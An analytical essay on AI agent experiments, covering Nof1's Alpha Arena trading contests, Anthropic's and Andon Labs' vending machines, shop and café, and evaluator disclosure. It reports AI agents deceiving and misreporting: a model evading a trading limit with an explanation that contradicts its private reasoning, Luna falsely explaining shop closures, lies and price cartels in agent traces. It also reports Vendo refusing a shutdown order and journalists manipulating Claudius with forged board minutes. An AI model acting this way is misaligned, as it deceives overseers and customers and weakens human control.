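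The models' ranking changed less than their balances. In the last three days, Qwen overtook DeepSeek and, by Azhang's figures, Gemini passed Grok. Over the same three days, DeepSeek lost 29 per cent of its account, while GPT-5 increased its small remaining balance by at least half. Earlier swings were even larger. The blogger Ross (2025) recalls in *Zero alpha* that on 27 October DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. Both would have looked like brilliant traders that day, but one finished the season up only 5 per cent.

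Journalists drew conclusions from the contest anyway. During the season, Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* said that Western models had lost 80 per cent of their capital in a week, but no model lost more than 63 per cent by either final count. After the season ended, HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*, a Thai news summary, presented the ranking as showing a clear gap in ability between Chinese and American models. If six equally good models finished in random order, the two Chinese ones would take the top two places one time in 15. They would take the bottom two just as often, and that result could also have been reported as a gap in ability.

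### What luck alone would produce

Suppose that none of the six models has any skill, and that luck typically moves an account by 15 per cent a day. Lucky and unlucky days partly cancel out, so the typical swing grows with the square root of the number of days:

15% × √17 ≈ 62 percentage points

With six such traders, the average gap between the best and the worst is about 2.5 times the typical swing:

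2.53 × 62 ≈ 157 percentage points

The gap between Qwen and GPT-5 was 81 points in Azhang's figures and 85 in Sina's, about half the gap that luck alone would produce.

The 15 per cent daily swing is an assumption, but a reasonable one for accounts with positions several times their own size. Claude's bitcoin position was 6.5 times its account, so a 2.3 per cent change in the price would have moved the account by about 15 per cent. The conclusion would also hold with daily swings of only 8 per cent, because luck would still produce an average gap of about 84 points.

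The calculation also assumes that days are independent, that the six accounts are independent and that gains and losses simply add up. The accounts were clearly not independent, because all six models traded the same coins. Two models that both bet on a rise will gain and lose together, which narrows the gap between them. If every pair of accounts had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap would shrink from 157 points to 111, still larger than the observed gap.

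Gains and losses also compound. With compounding, luck would typically leave the best account with nearly five times as much money as the worst, and Qwen finished with about three times as much as GPT-5. Compounding also makes losses more common than gains. An account that gains 15 per cent one day and loses 15 per cent the next is down by 2.25 per cent. Over 17 days of such swings, an unskilled trader has about a 62 per cent chance of losing money, even before fees. If none of the six models had any skill, we would expect three or four to lose money, and four did.

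Ross reached a similar conclusion by simulation. He wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and at a similar pace. In about 10 per cent of runs, it did as well as the best model had done midway through the season. The model's result is weaker evidence of skill than that figure suggests, because the model was the best of six, and six independent random traders would have a 47 per cent chance of producing at least one such result. By the end of the season, Ross saw no sign that any of the models had beaten chance.

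More time would help, but it would take a lot of it. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the typical size of its swings. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 means that the strategy earns as much in an average year as it typically swings in a year. After T years, its average return stands this many standard errors above zero:

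Sharpe ratio × √T

Statisticians usually want a result to be about two standard errors above zero before they stop attributing it to luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need four years to reach that threshold. Showing that this trader is better than an unskilled one, whose returns are independent and equally volatile, would take eight years because luck affects both results. A model would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to pass the first test in 17 days.

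Leverage multiplies the effects of skill and luck by the same amount, so the Sharpe ratio and the time needed to tell skill from luck stay roughly the same. Nof1 argues that leverage speeds up results and therefore learning, but it only makes large gains and losses arrive sooner.

### What Nof1 conceded, and what it changed

Nof1 acknowledged most of these problems before the season ended. In its account of the contest, the firm warned that early success might be luck, that the sample was small and the period short, and that the wording of the instructions could favour some models. It had also seen the ranking change from one run to the next, and wrote that it didn't intend to name a permanent best trading model from a single run.

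Nof1 was less consistent about how hard the task should be. In its account, Nof1 says it wanted to give the models a hard problem "without setting them up to fail". After four of the models had lost money, Azhang said the team had "intentionally put the models in a difficult position", since language models are bad at reading long series of numbers and these had been given nothing else. A heavy loss here shows little about how the same models would trade with news, search and better tools.

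Season 1.5 was a partial improvement. For two weeks from 20 November 2025, eight models traded contracts linked to the prices of US technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Sina describes four contests, in each of which every model had $10,000. One was a baseline with no special rules, another set strict limits on losses, a third showed the models their rivals' balances and ranks, and a fourth lifted the restrictions on leverage.

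Running the four contests in the same two weeks was a good decision because the prices were the same in each, so the market couldn't be the reason a model did better under one set of rules than another. But each model had only one account per contest, so the difference could come from the rules or from randomness in the model's answers. To separate the two, Nof1 needed several accounts for each model in each contest.

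The models made a profit in six of the 32 accounts, and together they lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 did best, with a gain of 12 per cent across all four contests. About 70 per cent of its profit came from one contest, in which it gained 35 per cent and had access to the other models' results. That gain may have come from using those results or from luck in a single account.

If the 32 accounts were independent and each had an even chance of making money, six or fewer would make a profit about once in 3,700 tries. But the same eight models were trading the same few shares in the same two weeks, so one bad week for technology shares could hurt most of the accounts at once. The result is still evidence that models don't reliably make money by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence than those odds imply.

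Before the first season ended, Nof1 wrote that it was close to finalising Season 2, which would have more statistical rigour. Season 2 hadn't started when Sina's article appeared. Business Standard reports that the models in Season 2 will be able to search the web, think for longer and take several steps before they trade. According to Sina, Nof1 also plans a longer contest, models of its own and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding.

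A baseline comparison is overdue. Blockworks introduced the first season as a test of whether models could beat buying and holding bitcoin, but according to Sina, the season had no such comparison. Random traders with the same leverage, like Ross's, would be a fairer baseline, because holding bitcoin is far less risky than the trading these models did.

### What the trade records are good for

If every model made decisions as often as Claude did during its bitcoin trade, each made roughly 11,500 during the first season. Most were decisions to do nothing, so they add little evidence about which models trade well. But they provide plenty of data on how the models behave, and Nof1 learned more about that behavior than its ranking shows.

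Some differences between the models were large. Gemini made 238 trades in the season and Qwen made 43. In Nof1's trial runs before the launch, Grok held its positions the longest. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and reported the most confidence, while GPT-5 reported the least. Confidence was not visibly related to success. GPT-5 also used the highest average leverage of the six, about 17, according to Datawallet. An owner would want to know that the agent reporting the least confidence borrowed most heavily.

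Fees are another useful measure, because they depend much less on luck than profits do. By 31 October the six models had paid more than $4,700 in total, or about 8 per cent of the money they started with. Qwen traded rarely but had paid the most, $1,565, because its positions were so large. Gemini had paid $1,284. In early tests, fees had used up most of the models' small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer and larger trades. The patience that observers admired in some of the models was therefore partly a result of those instructions.

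Nof1's best findings came from tests that changed one thing at a time. When it listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them backwards, even though the instructions explained the order. Reversing the list fixed the mistake. Models also behaved inconsistently when the instructions used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, until Nof1 defined the terms. These faults could cost a real user money, and another firm could check them in an afternoon without opening a trading account.

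In another test, Nof1 told a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that it couldn't choose to hold more than three times in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then used a loophole, submitting a new trading plan before going back to holding. It gave an innocuous explanation for the plan that didn't match its private reasoning, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

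Ross doubts that the differences in trading style mean much. He suspects they come from each model's preference for certain words. He may be right about the cause, but a firm about to give a model money still needs to know if it almost never bets that prices will fall.

A more serious problem is that the models' habits may come from their instructions. Nof1 found that trivial changes in wording altered how the models traded. Season 1.5 offers a check, since it used new instructions and a new market. Qwen, which had traded patiently in the first season, made 1,418 trades in one of the four contests, while Grok 4.20 made 158 under the same instructions. Qwen's earlier patience was therefore specific to one harness and one fortnight.

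Other habits persisted when the contest moved from cryptocurrencies to shares. In the first season, Claude rarely bet on prices falling, Gemini often did, and Qwen took large risks. Azhang described all three the same way after Season 1.5. Two seasons are not many, but a habit seen in both markets is more likely to come from the model than one seen only once.

### "Performance art"

A host of Latent Space who used to work in finance told Andon Labs' founders that AI trading tests are "performance art", though he didn't name Nof1. He argued that nobody can predict the future, so a trader's wins depend on events that have nothing to do with the trader. He preferred Andon Labs' tests because they are more controlled, which is true of the simulations but much less true of the shop.

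The best reply is that live trading prevents a form of cheating, which the host's objection doesn't address. Trading strategies are usually tested on past prices, but this doesn't work for a language model. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 was trained on data showing that markets crashed that month. Tomorrow's prices can't be in any model's training data, which is a major advantage in a field where test questions regularly leak into training.

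However, the reply justifies using live prices, not real money. Nof1 could give each model a hundred accounts of imaginary money to trade at live prices, for little more than the cost of running the models. The firm answers that imaginary trading leaves out real fees, delays and opponents who try to profit from a trader's mistakes. These matter a great deal to a large fund, but for accounts this small, someone could probably estimate most of the costs from the exchange's published fees and prices. One clear benefit of real trades is that they leave a record outsiders can check.

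A hundred accounts per model would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they would all trade during the same few weeks, so a model that tends to bet on rising prices would still look skilled if prices rose. To reduce that kind of luck, a test needs more months or more markets. If a model had a Sharpe ratio of 1 in each of four unrelated markets, splitting its money equally among them would double the ratio, and one year would be enough instead of four. The six coins in the first season don't count as six unrelated markets, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together.

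Academic researchers have also begun to test models in live markets. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live benchmark covering several markets and was posted four days before Alpha Arena began. In July 2026, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) announced a test of models as independent currency traders. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by the school's researchers Jiang, Li and colleagues, sets out to compare GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and other models in the market at the same time. University teams don't need a contest to attract customers, but luck could distort a ranking based on a few weeks of currency trading, just as it could distort Nof1's.

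Scoring something other than profit can also provide more evidence. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund run by language models, asks ten models to predict whether companies' earnings estimates will go up or down. According to Business Standard, ChatGPT was right 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Over 100 independent forecasts, that would be well above what coin tosses would be likely to achieve. But coin tosses may be the wrong comparison if most of the estimates moved in the same direction that quarter, and the firm has a fund to promote. The method is still sound, because one quarter provides many separate predictions to score instead of a single account balance.

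Combining results from several contests also helps. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 arenas in which models trade or make market forecasts. Every arena had at least one profitable model, as chance would produce in a group of any size, but the typical model made money in only two of the 11. If profit and loss were equally likely and the arenas were independent, a result that poor would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The true probability is higher because the arenas share models and some months, and Moran considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Still, the combined results are better evidence than any single ranking that models trading on their own don't usually earn back their costs.

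Public contests may also miss successful trading bots. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no bot with a lasting advantage. He expects anyone who builds one to keep it secret, because trading with it will pay better than attracting followers.

### Measurement and audience

Several features of Alpha Arena would belong in any serious test. The models get equal data and face prices that nobody has seen in advance, and outsiders can check their trades. Season 1.5's parallel contests were also useful for measurement, though they had too few accounts. Leverage has some scientific use because Nof1 wanted to see whether models follow risk rules when a mistake is expensive.

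But high leverage also makes a contest exciting to watch. So does giving each model one account, because six named competitors are much easier to follow than the average of several hundred accounts. The running ranking gives reporters a new leader to write about, though it adds nothing to the final data. On the first day of Season 1.5, ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro was ahead with an average profit of just over $500. During the first season, people could bet on which model would win, which would lose the most and whether any would reach $50,000.

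Nof1 calls visibility "part of the method" and hopes the attention will turn AI researchers away from exam-like tests. The contests have succeeded in drawing attention, with more than 50 million views on social media, according to Sina. A year of trading with little leverage and dozens of simulated accounts per model would test skill much better, but the models would probably finish only a few percentage points apart, and hardly anyone would bet on the result.

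## Who is on the other side of the experiments, and why were they chosen?

A trading contest needs a market, and a shop needs customers, staff and suppliers. Whoever picks these counterparties has a lot of control over the experiment's results.

### Anthropic's staff

Andon Labs' first real customers were people who worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The founders were afraid of vandals and already had a client with an office they could use. Backlund told Latent Space that they reused almost all the code from their simulation, and Petersson said the first version took about three days.

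Publicity does not explain this choice well. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's account of the first month, the agent had a breakdown on 31 March 2025. The machine was therefore already running about three weeks before the simulation first went viral at Easter, when Andon Labs still had almost no audience.

Anthropic called the agent Claudius and ran it on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The staff knew they were dealing with their employer's model. They talked to it over Slack and tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could. They stood to gain cheap goods and some fun, and Anthropic learned where its model was weak.

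Claudius had the wrong information about who it was emailing. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the outside wholesalers without telling it. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but concedes that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive".

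The customers caused many of the losses. They talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, a free bag of crisps and a free tungsten cube. One employee had jokingly requested a tungsten cube, which made the cubes popular with others. Claudius then priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, and this caused the steepest fall in the value of the business. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99 per cent of its customers by one customer's estimate.

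Claudius also made mistakes when nobody was manipulating it. Someone offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. Customers in an ordinary office would have played fewer tricks, but they would probably have run into similar faults.

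Petersson described the range of people at Anthropic as "very narrow". They kept ordering unusual objects, so Andon Labs designed a later version of the machine with drawers to hold such items.

### Why the second phase went better

In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs wrote that none of its vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its team regularly stepped in. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

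Anthropic's second *Project Vend* account (December 2025) reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which tended to raise prices and lengthen waits but made its promises more realistic.

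Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius strict. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Seymour's involvement.

The customers had also changed. Anthropic writes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement came from easier customers. The models, tools and instructions changed over the same months, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic could have isolated the customers' effect by having the old version serve them for a few weeks.

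Some of the staff moved on to other tricks. During a vote on Seymour's name, they convinced Claudius that the vote was for an actual chief executive and that one of them had won. Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson says the winner resigned the next day.

### Journalists

Anthropic says that when its own staff lost interest in attacking Claudius, it handed the agent to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom because it wanted a hostile environment it didn't control.

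Joanna Stern accepted the invitation in mid-November 2025, stocked the machine herself and wrote the Journal's story, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. In the first week the reporters used the phase one version of Claudius, which kept to its rules while only a handful of them could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Her colleague Rob Barry invented a company rule and ordered it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, gave them all away and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

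The same model resisted a few people but gave in to many, which shows how much the result depended on the customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing record of messages may also have become too long for Claudius to keep track of its rules.

The $1,000 loss is less impressive than it sounds. Much of it was probably the PlayStation, which the Journal returned. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* also reports that Claudius could spend at most $80 on its own on a single purchase. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either a person approved the order or nobody enforced the limit.

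The second version used Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour in charge. It refused price cuts until Long produced a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. Seymour accepted that the board had suspended its powers, and everything was free again.

A commentator in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen. It must at least have had a good idea of what would happen in the first week, since it had reported the same weakness in June. Most of the best anecdotes, including the PlayStation, the fish and the wine, came from that week, when the experiment used a version that Anthropic had already replaced. The second version's collapse was more informative because it showed that a supervisor running on the same model may fall for the same forgery.

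The reporters were customers, attackers and publishers at once. A free PlayStation makes a much better story than crisps bought at full price, so Claudius was more likely to fail and the public was more likely to hear about it. The failure was still real, and Stern didn't hide her colleagues' part in it. But it is almost no evidence of how often customers in an ordinary office would forge board minutes.

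Anthropic also gained from the story. Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous weaknesses in its models, praised the reporters and described even this chaos as enormous progress. He said the model running the machine had fewer safeguards than the public version. The snack machine's bankruptcy did Anthropic little harm, and readers learned that the company expects a model like Claudius to make money one day.

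Anthropic's need for fresh attackers only partly explains why it chose a newspaper. The most obvious thing a newsroom adds is publicity. Security consultants or an insurance company's staff could also have attacked Claudius, but they wouldn't have published a story about it.

OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) lists the test in a database of AI incidents and gives the financial loss as the reason. Anyone who uses such entries to estimate how often agents fail will therefore count a failure that Anthropic invited by running the test.

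Andon Labs used the same approach when it let Fortune's journalists test its agent Vendo before the magazine's conference. Lichtenberg reports that they immediately tried to break it. Vendo rejected the hotel letter that one of them had forged with Claude. It also refused to buy edible insects or marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place.

Vendo resisted a forgery, whereas Claudius had fallen for one, which may mean that agents had improved. But Long had worked on Claudius for hours and knew a lot about boardroom coups, so Claudius faced the harder attack. Vendo also refused when a member of staff told it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Petersson wondered aloud whether this showed an instinct for self-preservation. A more ordinary explanation is that a customer has no right to shut down a business, and Vendo was being as cautious as it had been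 about the letter.

### Applicants and staff

To staff the San Francisco shop, Luna advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell them it was an AI, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Some job applicants were therefore taking part in an experiment without knowing it.

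Moneywise quotes Backlund as saying that the main aim was to show that AI can hire and manage people. An agent can show this just as well if it tells applicants that it is an AI, which weakens the scientific argument for keeping quiet, that people may answer differently if they know they are talking to a machine. Felix Johnson, one of those hired, said he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. An applicant who discovers halfway through a call that the interviewer isn't human could reasonably suspect a scam. If Andon Labs had told Luna to identify itself, Luna's failure to do so would be a finding about the agent, but the firm would share the blame if it had left the decision to Luna.

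Backlund told Latent Space that the people who got the jobs are "fully aware" of what Luna is. Andon Labs is their legal employer, guarantees their pay, and promises them fair wages and full legal protection. A person or company had to be the employer because an AI can't legally employ anyone, but Petersson has said the firm would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. In the launch post, the company promised that "for now" nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

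These protections are right, but they limit what the shop can show. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* reports that an employee called it the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Workers who know that a human employer stands behind Luna have little to fear from it, so their behavior is weak evidence about life under an AI manager with real power. Petersson wants to use the shop to collect the ways an AI can be a bad employer, so that later systems can avoid them. A shop that protects its staff will miss the worst of these, which no decent experiment could include.

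The protections cover only people on the payroll, so they didn't help an applicant who spent an afternoon preparing for Luna's call and heard nothing more.

### The café in Stockholm

Mona, the café's agent, applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026) quotes these details from the firm's post and argues that it is unethical to take time from people who never agreed to take part.

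The objection is stronger for the police than for the suppliers. Suppliers earn money from the café and can charge for late changes or drop a tiresome customer. The police gain nothing, have to deal with whoever applies, and can't tell from an online form whether a person filled it in. Human café owners submit bad sketches too, and one café wastes only a few hours of official time. But Andon Labs expects agents to run many businesses and is now selling the software for it, and a thousand agents like Mona could keep a permit office busy for weeks.

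Hanna Petersson, a member of the firm's technical team, told AFP that the firm wants to see "what ethical questions arise" before AI employers are common (The Express Tribune, 2026). Willison's complaint raises one of those questions, so the firm can count it as a finding.

Swedish labour inspectors also gave Andon Labs something to boast about when they looked into the café and passed it. Lukas Petersson told executives about this at the Fortune conference. The inspectors were doing their ordinary job, but a pass from a strict European authority is useful when the audience might buy an agent.

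The firm has given two different reasons for choosing Stockholm. *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* quotes its post, which presents the move as a way to "add European bureaucracy" to the experiment. But Petersson told Latent Space that permits to sell food would have taken four months in San Francisco, compared with two weeks in Stockholm. He also wanted to see whether models trained largely on English text would get the details of Swedish permits right. Still, the shorter wait is a strong reason by itself, and the post makes the task sound harder than the founders had found it.

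Customers can easily tell that an AI runs the café. Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes a greeting that calls it the first café run by an AI, a wall phone for calling Mona, and a live display of the profit in kronor. A student told Euronews (2026) that she had come to see what an AI manager was like in practice.

This openness is fair to the customers but makes sales a worse measure of Mona's ability, because some people are paying to see the experiment. Hiding the AI would make sales a more accurate measure, but it would deceive the customers. Counting repeat customers would be better than either approach, since curiosity probably fades after a visit or two.

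The café struggled even with the sightseers. It had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to *Meet Mona* (2026), an AP report in Daily Sabah.

### Hyperliquid and its spectators

Nof1's agents trade with other traders on Hyperliquid, the cryptocurrency exchange, and don't negotiate with them. Those traders see an order at a certain price and have little reason to care whether a machine placed it. Nof1 had practical reasons to choose the exchange. Most stock exchanges close overnight, but cryptocurrencies trade day and night, which suits a harness that prompts each model for a decision every few minutes. An ordinary brokerage account would also have been private, so outsiders would have had to trust Nof1's figures.

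The same features suit a spectacle, since the audience can watch at any hour. The exchange shows only that an account exists and what it holds, but Nof1 published the addresses, so spectators could tell which account was Claude's. That let people check the results and follow a favourite.

Making positions public could in principle change the result. If 1,000 spectators copied Claude's $67,000 bet on bitcoin with $5,000 each, they would buy $5 million worth, about 75 times Claude's position. Their buying would push the price up slightly after Claude had bought, making Claude look a little more skilful. Billions of dollars of bitcoin change hands every day, so the effect would be tiny, but it could matter more for a less heavily traded coin.

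Other traders could also bet against the models. Claude's trade would have closed at a loss if bitcoin had fallen by about 1.5 per cent, and anyone who knew this could have tried to force the price down. People who had bet on the contest had a motive to try. But pushing bitcoin down by that much would cost far more than anyone could win from a $10,000 account. Nof1 could measure both effects by giving each model a second account and keeping its address secret until the end.

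The contest brought Hyperliquid attention and some fees, but no public evidence shows that Hyperliquid paid Nof1 or owned part of it. SUI Group is the only Nof1 investor with a documented interest in a trading venue, and it wants to attract users to a different blockchain. SUI Group announced its investment about six months after the first season, so it is unlikely to have influenced the original choice of Hyperliquid.

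### Convenience or publicity?

Andon Labs put most of its early machines in offices that the public couldn't enter, so publicity wasn't its only consideration. The firm's investor Y Combinator also had one for a while, which suggests that the founders went first to people they already knew. But Petersson said that the laboratories' bureaucracy made it impossible to add even a camera, so Andon Labs gave a camera to Bengt, the agent in its own office. Bengt then offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he posed for a photograph.

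Access and law explain the office machines and the choice of Stockholm well, but not why the firm moved on from vending machines. Petersson told the Fortune conference that six months after its installation, the first machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". That description was generous, given that in December 2025, at least eight months after the installation, Anthropic joked that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

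Most businesses would want to know how an agent does with customers who have stopped trying anything new, since their own customers mostly just want a drink, though a researcher could fairly reply that such customers have little left to teach. Anthropic's second report covers those calmer months and includes charts of profits and popular products. The Journal's three weeks produced the story that reporters still used to introduce Andon Labs the following spring.

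## What disclosure would let a reader judge these results?

Joanna Stern told her readers that a colleague had forged the board minutes that fooled Claudius, so they could take the forgery into account. Readers of most agent experiments are told less. A firm could help them a lot by publishing one page of answers with each result.

### A one-page statement

The firm would answer eleven questions, each of which exposes a particular way of misleading readers.

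- Who pays the firm, and roughly what share of its income comes from companies whose models it tests? A firm may go easy on a client it can't afford to lose. Broad bands, such as "under 10 per cent" or "over half", would be enough.
- What do the firm, its staff and its investors own that the result could make more valuable? Shares, cryptocurrencies, bets on the outcome and the firm's own products all count, because each gives somebody a reason to prefer one result.
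- Who chose the models, and why? A model looks better when its rivals are weak or out of date.
- Can a client or supplier read the results before publication, change them or block them? If so, the absence of bad news tells readers very little.
- What did the firm plan to measure, and when did it plan to stop? A dated answer from before the start makes it harder to stop at a lucky moment or to pick the most exciting measure afterwards.
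- How many runs did it start, finish and report, including trial runs? Readers need the total to tell a typical result from the best of twenty.
- When did it change the model, the instructions or the harness, and why? Otherwise it could replace a dull model without anyone noticing.
- When did people step in? Hints count as well as overruled decisions, because readers will otherwise credit or blame the agent for something a human did.
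- How did the firm find the incidents it quotes, and how much material did it search? A rare incident looks typical when it is the only one on show.
- Who were the counterparties, and what did they and the agent know about each other? People treat an agent differently if they have heard that it is gullible.
- Who can read the traces, and which parts? Without them, outsiders have to take most of the other answers on trust.

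### The shop and the trading contest

In this table, "open" means that the answer to a question is not in the founders' interviews or the press coverage. It may still be on the firm's own site, so "open" is not evidence that the firm is hiding it.

| Item | Andon Market | Alpha Arena, first season |
|---|---|---|
| Funders and clients | Partly disclosed: some names known, amounts open | Partly disclosed: 2026 investors known, earlier funding open |
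| Assets the result could move | Partly disclosed: the firm offers Pion, which runs the shop; shareholdings open | Partly disclosed: no Nof1 token; holdings of other coins open |
| Choice of models | Partly disclosed: models known, reasons open | Partly disclosed: models known, reasons open |
| Right to review or block | Open | Open |
| Question, measures, stopping rule | Partly disclosed: profit goal known, end date open | Partly disclosed: goal and end date known, date of the plan open |
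| Runs started, finished, reported | Partly disclosed: one shop known, unpublished trials open | Partly disclosed: six accounts known, number of trial runs open |
| Changes of model or harness | Partly disclosed: new model known, exact date and reason open | Partly disclosed: some changes before launch known, later ones open |
| Human interventions | Partly disclosed: examples known, full list open | Open |
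| Choice of quoted incidents | Partly disclosed: general method known, count open | Partly disclosed: readers can check the season's trades but not the trial runs |
| Counterparties | Partly disclosed: staff knew, some applicants did not; suppliers open | Disclosed: other traders on Hyperliquid |
| Access to traces | Partly disclosed: excerpts | Disclosed: trades, positions and stated reasoning |

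Alpha Arena has the only two full answers. According to Datawallet, the dashboards even separated profits from fees. A public record like this is valuable because it lets readers catch other people's mistakes, including Datawallet's. Its summary lists Sharpe ratios of 0.65 for Gemini, 0.59 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for DeepSeek. But Gemini and GPT-5 had lost most of their money, while DeepSeek had made a large profit, so the summary probably omits two minus signs. It also lists Claude's fees as the lowest, although Grok's are lower in its own figures. Anyone with the wallet addresses could check the fees and recalculate the ratios.

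Nof1 also handled the end of the season well. Datawallet had published the exact closing time by 31 October, three days before the season ended. A firm looking for the best moment to stop would have chosen 27 October, when two models had more than doubled their money.

Alpha Arena's main disclosure gap is about money. Datawallet says that Nof1 had no token of its own, which removes one obvious motive for exciting results. It is still unclear whether Nof1, its staff or its backers held any of the six coins or had bet on the contest, though a one-sentence statement from the firm would settle this.

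For the shop, the missing stopping rule matters more. When a host of Latent Space asked how long the shop would run, Petersson gave no date. He said that models would probably improve and that one day they might make a profit. Suppose the shop is really a losing business but has a 5 per cent chance each month of making a profit by luck. Over a 36-month lease, the chance of at least one profitable month is:

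1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

A headline about the first profitable month would therefore prove very little. Andon Labs could avoid the problem by announcing now that it will judge the shop on twelve months of revenue minus rent, wages, stock and the cost of the model.

Somebody on Hacker News has asked for a list of which decisions the shop's humans made and which its agent, Luna, made. Luna replied with a description in *On Running a Real Business*, writing that most decisions happen "without human input" and citing orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that nobody had approved first. It added that it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

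An agent's account of what it did is a poor substitute for the trace. Luna once closed the shop at weekends and said this would give the team a break. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had actually scheduled people for those weekends, then lost track of its scheduling tool and begun keeping its own notes, which became a mess. Only someone who could see the schedule would have known the explanation was false.

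The firm has been frank about how it finds incidents in its simulations. Petersson said that the team used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether the traces contained anything interesting "that we can tweet about". Claude Code found nothing that seemed worth posting in the traces from earlier models, but it reported about ten lies and about a hundred price cartels in those from Claude Opus 4.6.

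Asking the same question about every model makes the comparison fairer. But the search favours dramatic incidents, and it relies on Claude to judge what is interesting about its own behaviour. Andon Labs could address much of this by adding two sentences under each post that state the question it asked, the number of incidents the search returned and the number it published.

The firm should also disclose how much of each model's reasoning it could read. Petersson said that lies show up mostly in the reasoning, where evaluators can see a model planning them, and that the firm can't really read Grok's. A developer that hides its model's reasoning may therefore get a better honesty score.

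### What existing rules cover

Outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules and much less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations with a checklist, is the closest thing to a common standard. It was written by the AI Evaluator Forum, which was founded and is chaired by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

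*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, which is about 19 pages long. Under the clauses it quotes, evaluators state that the company had no organisational or financial control over them, disclose potential conflicts of interest, and say whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

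A question about employment "at the same time" doesn't cover former or future employers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, assessed Anthropic while one of its evaluators was in talks about a job there, and METR accurately answered no to this question. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the question required. Disclosure rules in other fields also cover the past. The journal PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

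Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could continue as an assessor. Both cases show how an evaluator can have a serious conflict of interest and still pass a long checklist, though neither shows that an evaluator changed a result.

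Andon Labs could probably meet the condition about control, since none of the laboratories is known to own or run it. But like any evaluator, it may hold back to protect its future access, a problem Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 can't address. The standard would also do little about the pressure on these firms to produce a good story.

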